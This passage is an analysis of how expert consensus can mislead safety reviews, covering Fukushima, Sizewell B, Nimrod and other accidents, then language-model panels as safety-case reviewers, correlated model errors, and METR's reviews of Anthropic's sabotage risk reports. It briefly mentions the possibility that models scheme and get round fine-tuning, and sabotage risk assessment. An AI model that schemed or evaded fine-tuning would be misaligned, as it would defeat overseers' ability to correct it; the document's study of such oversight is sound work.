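At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, people did the tsunami analysis, read it and followed the accepted method. In the 1960s, the plant's designers allowed for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on waves from a Chilean earthquake that reached a nearby port in 1960. In 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. Analysts model the earthquakes behind large past tsunamis, vary details such as the position and angle of each fault, and take the highest wave that results.

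The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), applied the method and got 5.7 metres. It made modest changes to the plant and reported the result to the regulator, which raised no objection. A recalculation in 2009 with newer data gave 6.1 metres.

The method started from known earthquakes, and the historical record contained no great tsunami earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima. Analysts could vary the details of a known earthquake to see how much worse it might have been, but this could not show whether one might happen where none was on record. Everyone who used the method correctly assumed that none would, so they would have agreed on the tsunami height and all been wrong.

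The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2015 report on the accident describes the method as based on consensus. The Japanese parliament's commission, which reported in 2012, was more critical of how that consensus arose. It pointed out that the power industry supplied more than half of the committee that wrote the method, and that the utilities paid for the research. The engineering society, TEPCO and the regulator all accepted the height, but they all relied on the same method, and TEPCO, which had to pay for any sea wall, belonged to the industry that had helped to write it.

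In July 2002, a government earthquake research body said that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used this assumption in a trial calculation and got a higher estimate, a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The ground around four of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi was 10 metres above sea level.

TEPCO's managers asked the engineering society to study the question, and in the meantime they kept the plant running on the lower figure and built no extra defences. They had some grounds for caution, since specialists disagreed about the forecast and the society was the recognised authority. But they were asking the society to judge a challenge to its own consensus. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly 14 or 15 metres flooded the plant and disabled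 most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

The trial calculation came close to the actual height partly by luck. The engineers had assumed an earthquake of a little over magnitude 8, and the actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0, which releases more than ten times as much energy. Their estimate was still the better warning, because they no longer assumed that the future would resemble a few centuries of records.

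### How doubts changed the claim at Sizewell B

Reviewers of the Sizewell B reactor's protection system also had reason to doubt a figure the safety case depended on, and the regulators accepted a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, ten times weaker than the original. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the change to doubts about the quality of the software's development process. The reviewers changed the claim to one that people with different opinions of the software could accept, so they didn't need to settle their disagreement. The rest of the plant's safety analysis had to use the weaker figure.

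The change also made the claim easier to test, because it cut the required number of failure-free demands from about 30,000 to about 3,000. A regulator who accepts a weaker claim in place of a disputed one may therefore be able to replace some expert judgment with evidence.

This outcome depended on the backup hardware system, which made a weaker claim acceptable. If the plant had needed the original figure, the regulators would have had to require more evidence, reject the system or overrule the doubters.

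Sizewell B's later record doesn't show that the doubters were right. They doubted that the evidence supported the original claim, which the software may well have met. The plant started up in 1995. If it has called on the protection system about once a year since then, a system that failed on 1 in 100 demands would still have had a 74% chance of working every time. The plant's operating history therefore can't be used to distinguish a system ten times worse than the accepted claim from one ten times better.

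### Probative blindness

The Nimrod safety case made people more confident without telling them much about the aircraft. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call this probative blindness, which they define as a property of a particular safety activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". To identify it, they require that someone carried out the activity, people intended or believed it would provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs about safety didn't change as a result.

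They looked for such activities before four accidents, and two of their cases closely resemble the Nimrod approvals. In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787 aircraft because a short circuit in one cell spread to its neighbours. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, had driven a nail through a cell in a test and concluded that this wouldn't happen. It had properly documented only one such test. That test used a development unit, below the battery's maximum operating temperature, in a set-up that didn't fully match the aircraft.

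Thales, which designed the surrounding system, used GS Yuasa's figures in its fault trees. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. All four organisations accepted the same conclusion, mostly because of that test. Unlike QinetiQ, the later reviewers examined the analysis, but they didn't question its underlying assumption. Rae and Alexander add that each new reviewer knew that the previous ones had found the battery safe.

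Their other close parallel is the Australian government's 2009 programme to pay for home insulation, during which four installers died. Two of them were electrocuted while fixing foil insulation with metal staples. The department running the programme hired consultants to help assess its risks. The consultants later said they weren't experts in the risks and had only helped the department identify them, while the department said it had hired them as the experts. The finished risk register left out workplace safety, although people had discussed it in earlier meetings. Each side could cite the other's participation as a reason to trust the assessment, although neither had supplied the expertise.

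Earlier agreement can also make later disagreement harder. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam had repeatedly come off shuttle fuel tanks during launch, and reviewers had repeatedly accepted the risk as tolerable. A briefing for a flight in 2002 put the chance of foam coming off the relevant area at 1%. Investigators later estimated it at 10%. When foam hit Columbia's wing on the next flight, any engineer who called it a danger would have contradicted a recent consensus that many of the people involved had helped to reach.

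A crew can also repeat a check until it gives the expected answer, much as a Delphi organiser may add rounds until the panel agrees. In 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested whether the cement in a well was holding back the oil and gas. They attributed the unfavourable first results to a supposed "bladder effect" and accepted the result of a different version of the test, although a pressure reading still indicated a leak.

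The next table applies Rae and Alexander's three requirements to the Nimrod, Fukushima and Sizewell B. They mention the Nimrod only briefly and don't discuss the other two.

| Activity | Carried out? | Meant to reveal danger? | Belief unchanged? | Probatively blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ's reading of the Nimrod reports | No | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody did it |
| Nimrod handover meetings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
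| TEPCO's 2002 tsunami calculation | Yes | Yes | No, the height rose from 3.1 to 5.7 metres | Not by this test |
| TEPCO's 2008 trial calculation | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, it revealed the danger |
| Review of the Sizewell B software | Yes | Yes | No, the claim became ten times weaker | No |

Rae and Alexander's concept of probative blindness fits the Nimrod handover best. It fits BAE's own work less well, because BAE's staff knew that many hazards were open, and Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately didn't say how many. Rae and Alexander assume that people acted reasonably given their beliefs, and set aside wilful negligence, so the concept doesn't cover people who hide a gap they know about. It may still apply to those who rely on them.

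The 2002 tsunami calculation changed what TEPCO believed, so it fails the third requirement for blindness. Yet it could detect only some dangers, and it could not have shown the one that mattered, that a great earthquake might happen off Fukushima. It also made matters worse in one respect, because a higher revised figure looks like evidence that the profession has taken the danger seriously. The 2008 calculation did show this danger, but it failed because the managers treated the warning as a question for further study.

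Another weakness of the third requirement is that even a thorough test leaves people's beliefs unchanged if the system is safe, because there is nothing to find. It is more useful to ask whether the activity would have changed anyone's mind if the danger had been there. Investigators know after an accident that the danger was there, but an organiser who wants to answer the question beforehand needs another method, such as planting flaws.

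### What accident records leave out

Nearly every major system that fails was approved by someone, so inquiries will keep finding reviewers who agreed and were wrong, even if reviewers are almost always right. Inquiry records also leave out the approved systems that never failed, and without those nobody can work out how often approved systems fail.

Two hypothetical industries have each approved 1,000 systems. In both, a sound system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident during its life. The industries differ in how many flawed systems their reviewers approved and in how dangerous the flaws are.

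| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems among the 1,000 approved | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that a flawed system has an accident | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected accidents in flawed systems | 2 | 2 |
| Expected accidents in sound systems | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Flawed systems that nobody investigates | 8 | 98 |

The inquiries in the two industries would look similar, even though reviewers in industry B approved ten times as many flawed systems. Each industry would have about three accidents to investigate, two of them involving a flaw that every reviewer had missed. Only 1% of approved systems in one industry and 10% in the other are flawed, but someone who read only the inquiries might think most are.

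Rae and Alexander suggest several conditions that lead to probative blindness, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe, a focus on compliance, and a schedule that leaves no time to fix problems. They also say these conditions are common in many, if not most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems. If so, many organisations with the same conditions have had no accident, and the four accidents they studied can't show how much the conditions raise the risk. Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which existing accounts already gave beliefs about safety an important role, and they took the investigators' causal claims at face value. They describe their own conclusions about causes as cautious hypotheses.

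After an accident, investigators also know which hazard to look for. Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. That is plausible, since H73 was on the hazard list and needed attention. But in 2004 it was one of many open hazards, and an assessor with time to pursue only a few might have chosen others. Hindsight matters less for his criticism of QinetiQ, because signing off reports without reading them was wrong whatever they contained.

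Japanese judges have disagreed about what TEPCO's managers should have concluded in 2008. In 2019, a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence and doubted that the earthquake forecast was reliable enough to oblige them to act. In 2022, other judges of the same court found the forecast credible in a shareholders' lawsuit and ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2025. Criminal and civil cases have different standards of proof, which explains part of the difference. But even knowing that the tsunami had come, the judges disagreed about how seriously people should have taken the warning beforehand.

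Even the facts of an accident can rest on agreement between experts. Most of the Nimrod's wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it properly. Haddon-Cave accepted the military board's account of the fire partly because two other agencies, one British and one American, had confirmed its main conclusions. A coroner disagreed about where the fuel probably came from, but Haddon-Cave rejected that view as contrary to the evidence. Haddon-Cave may well be right, but the agencies worked from the same photographs and recordings as the board, and they also lacked most of the wreckage.

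A regulator could estimate how often reviewers approve safety cases without proper scrutiny by sampling approved cases at random, including those of systems with no accidents. Investigators could check what each approver had read and how many hazards were open when they signed. Rae and Alexander propose a similar study of normal operation to measure how often safety activities lead to significant changes in a design. Such a study would have exposed the poor review of the Nimrod safety case even if the aircraft had not caught fire. It would probably not have flagged Fukushima's tsunami calculation, because TEPCO had applied the standard method and the regulator had seen the result.

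## Language models as reviewers and panel members

Checking a random sample of approved safety cases would take a lot of expert reading. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Some researchers have therefore tried giving part of the work to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. One group built a panel out of a language model and took agreement within the panel as a sign of reliability. Yu's group had models review assurance cases and asked people to rate the reviews.

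### A Delphi panel with one model in every seat

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, needed probabilities for the lowest-level claims in a safety case for an advanced AI system. The case argues that the system can't help attackers carry out cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the developer will take the system offline within a day if the safety case stops holding. Someone has to forecast whether executives would really do that, given what it would cost them. Barrett and colleagues put such questions to simulated experts, using a variation of the Delphi method:

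1. The program sets up 50 experts and gives them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, so ten roles appear twice. One model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answers for all of them.
2. Each expert gets a description of the question and returns a probability between 0% and 100%. Barrett and colleagues use a high "temperature", a setting that makes the model's answers more random, to get a range of views.
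3. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 50 answers. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the panel stops.
4. Otherwise, the experts get a summary with the group's statistics and everyone's answers, and they answer again. There are at most five rounds.
5. The final probability is a weighted average. The more an expert's answers varied from round to round, the less weight that expert gets.

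The stopping rule rewards agreement, as in any Delphi exercise that runs until consensus, and its measure of agreement works badly for rare disasters. Suppose half of the experts put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and the other half at 10%. The standard deviation is just under 5 points, so the panel stops after one round, although the estimates differ by a factor of 100. A panel split evenly between 40% and 60% would have to continue, even though 60% is only 1.5 times 40%.

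Experts get more weight the less their answers change between rounds. If one expert answers 20%, 20% and 21% in three rounds and another answers 20%, 45% and 60%, the first gets about 35 times as much weight as the second. An expert whose answer never changes has a standard deviation of zero, which would make the weight infinite, so the program needs an extra rule for that case.

Barrett and colleagues defend the weights as favouring "stable and credible contributions". Among Dalkey's students at RAND, those who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate, because some students knew more than others. But here one model supplies every answer, so an expert that keeps its first answer has no more information than one that changes it. The difference between them comes from the role and from chance.

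### What the forecasting check shows

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. The questions appeared after 1 December 2023 and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it should not have seen the answers. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, even though the Metaculus forecasters had later information.

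Good calibration doesn't require knowing much about individual events. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a panel that gave every event a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which 40 would happen. Barrett and colleagues found that their panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, and they think this is why it was better calibrated.

Their more relevant finding is that the panel's answers tended to be more spread out on questions it got wrong. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.053), so the evidence is suggestive at best. Part of the link may also arise because a forecast near 50% is likely to be wrong and leaves the most room for answers to spread in both directions.

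Barrett and colleagues suggest that the answers agree when a question resembles established patterns in the training data and vary when it doesn't. If so, agreement within the panel measures how familiar the question is to the model. Such agreement is a reasonable guide to accuracy on ordinary political and business events, but a poor one where the familiar answer is wrong, as it was for everyone who used the standard tsunami method at Fukushima.

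They then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case) was true. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning, was 19%. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues see as a strength of the method. But ten runs of one model measure only reliability, and there are no known correct answers to check the estimates against.

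The panel's estimates are also too imprecise for judging the safety case. In a fragment with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the overall claim needed 99.3% confidence in each component. The estimates would probably vary less between runs near 100%, but they would need to be precise to tenths of a percentage point.

The arithmetic behind that requirement came from the two methods of Assurance 2.0 that multiply confidences or add up doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low confidence in the top claim almost regardless of how the argument is built. Their new method still starts from subjective judgments, "preferably achieved through consensus", so any error the assessors share carries over into its results.

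### Four models review four assurance cases

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, including those for a painkiller pump and an instant messaging server. The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, such as whether the argument is well formed and whether its premises support its conclusion. The researchers used three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

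Yu and colleagues had no list of the correct findings, because the expert reviews that could have supplied one are not public. They rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 on three measures:

- **Informativeness:** how concretely the review explains the problems it reports.
- **Coherence:** how free it is of false or nonsensical statements.
- **Usefulness:** how much it would help the person writing the case.

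Two co-authors separately rated a random sample and then met several times to agree on guidelines. One of them then rated all 960 reviews alone. The main text gives no figure for how closely the two agreed on the sample, so it is hard to know how much the scores depend on that one rater. The table shows the average over the three measures.

| Model | Plain instructions | Step-by-step instructions | Step-by-step, with an example review |
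|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Better instructions helped every model, but mostly with presentation. With step-by-step instructions and an example, GPT-4.1's informativeness score improved from 3.2 to 1.3 (lower is better). Its coherence score, the only measure that directly penalises false statements, stayed at 2.2. The step-by-step instructions told the models to name each problem, describe it and suggest a fix, which is much of what the informativeness score rewards.

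The models also scored the assurance cases themselves. The four models agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would produce. Kappa among them ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. Their average scores were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale where 5 means totally flawed, so the averages alone make it look as if they agreed that the cases were middling.

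Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help reviewers but can't yet replace them. All four models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. In the pump's safety case, for example, two different goals are labeled G3, and only one lacks supporting evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked it.

Anyone can count the duplicated labels, so they could have served as a small answer key, much like planted flaws. Yu and colleagues report that the models consistently found at least half of the duplicates but not always all of them. This result is firmer than any of the ratings, though it concerns the easiest kind of flaw to find.

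### What agreement with human reviewers proves

Some of the ratings rest on assumptions that the assessor shared with the people who wrote the cases. The models often complained that a case relied on documents it didn't explain. Yu and colleagues marked these complaints as unhelpful, reasoning that professionals would know the documents. But the documents weren't public, so the assessor presumably hadn't read them either. QinetiQ also accepted reports it hadn't read when it signed off the Nimrod safety case.

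Close agreement with a human reviewer proves that a language model is about as accurate as that reviewer, whatever the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose the two each judge 100 safety cases sound or unsound, and their verdicts differ on four. Their error counts can then differ by at most four, so the model makes between 6 and 14 errors if the human makes 10, and between 36 and 44 if the human makes 40.

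If a language model nearly always gives the same verdict as a particular human reviewer, a developer could reasonably use it in place of that reviewer to save time. It would be a poor addition to a panel that already includes the reviewer, because it would also repeat the reviewer's mistakes. If the human reviewers share a blind spot, scoring models by their agreement with those reviewers favours models with the same blind spot.

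### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using several models from different companies is an obvious improvement on a panel of 50 copies of one model, but their mistakes are still far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models on several sets of questions with known answers. It found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. Models from the same company share wrong answers more often, and so do more accurate models.

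A simple formula turns the correlation between errors into a number of independent reviewers. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. This is the same calculation as for the ten assessors who all read one test report. However many reviewers join, the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine models that judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models that anyone can download and run, and found that changing the model family, the style of instruction or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. In one example, ten models cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. The result was statistically significant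 by the usual standard when the votes were treated as independent, but not when each pair was treated as one observation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closest to Barrett and colleagues' task. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent reviewers | Most that any number of such models could be worth |
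|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Three forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates how alike the models are. When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster errs in the same direction, and two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its figure with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research by others, so the questions may not have been comparable.

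*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (October 2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but if the questions have four options, fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

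*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looks at medical exam questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed in the first round. This happened on 55% to 59% of questions in three test sets, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so roughly one question in ten got a unanimous wrong answer.

The most favourable evidence comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which argues that agreement between different models can check an answer better than a model trained to grade each step of the reasoning. On 198 science questions, the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer only six times, and four of those were genuine shared errors. Those four are 2% of all the questions, but the share among unanimous answers must be somewhat higher. In each of the four, the models had made the same conventional assumption, such as the units in which chemists usually report a quantity of heat.

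When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key is sometimes wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) describes a question that all four models answered with D, although the official answer is B. The models may share a misconception, or the question may be faulty. An organiser who scores reviewers against a key can use such cases to decide which answers to recheck.

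### What this means for panels of several models

Models on a panel shouldn't vote, and neither should human reviewers, because an objection that only one of them raises may be right. Following up every objection means checking false alarms too, and Yu and colleagues' models produced many of them.

Giving a model a different role seems to do little. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts, which is a bad sign for a panel whose variety comes from 40 job titles. Giving them retrieved evidence against their answer worked better, as a relevant fact did for Dalkey's students. The evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

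Even so, most of the wrong verdicts remained after the challenge. If a panel gave 1,000 unanimous answers and 134 were wrong, the proportion in the best of the three test sets, then at those rates 98 to 115 wrong answers would remain and would still make up 10% to 13% of the answers that stood.

An organiser can also measure how alike two models are before putting them on the same panel. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and counts how often both models of a pair give the same wrong answer. The same test would work on planted flaws in safety cases. None of these studies used safety cases. Multiple-choice questions give every model the same wrong answers to choose from, so errors in open-ended reviews may be less alike, but nobody seems to have checked this.

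### Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

AI developers have begun to publish documents much like safety cases for their own models, and outside organisations have reviewed some of them. As of November 2026, no two outside reviewers seem to have published separate judgments of the same claim, so nobody can say how often such reviewers agree.

Most of the published reviews come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. All three reviews in the table concern Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

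| Document | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude models, summer 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other materials | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Found the evidence mostly clear, but the reasoning weak in several places |
| Section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report | Non-public materials, some from an earlier review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |

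METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first. The closest thing to a second opinion is another review that Anthropic published, but its reviewers worked for Anthropic.

The review of the section on automated research shows that a shared verdict can reveal little about the argument behind it. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

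A regulator who recorded only the two verdicts would see agreement, although the reviewer had rejected the developer's argument and reached the same conclusion by a different one. This makes the conclusion more credible, since it no longer depends on the survey, but it makes the safety case less credible.

METR also published two versions of this review, one of the report as METR first received it and one of the revised text Anthropic planned to publish. It recommends that readers use the original review. Like the first-round answers of a Delphi panel, that version shows what the reviewer thought before the two sides worked towards a common text.

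Other arrangements come close to allowing a comparison between reviewers, but do not provide one. SecureBio has also reported on an Anthropic risk report, but it specialises in biological risk, whereas METR's reviews concern sabotage and automated research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so readers can compare four developers but not two assessors of one developer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but the commentator thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

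METR's access has since grown. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees would have company hardware, office space and broadly similar access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. More access lets a reviewer find problems that the developer left out of its report, but it also means the reviewer works more with the developer's data and tools.

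In a report published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team, which a single published estimate would normally hide. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But he and METR had largely the same data, so a misleading internal benchmark could have misled both.

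According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. A second organisation with the same access could check it. If both wrote down their verdicts and reasons before talking to each other, a regulator could for the first time compare two outside judgments of one frontier developer.
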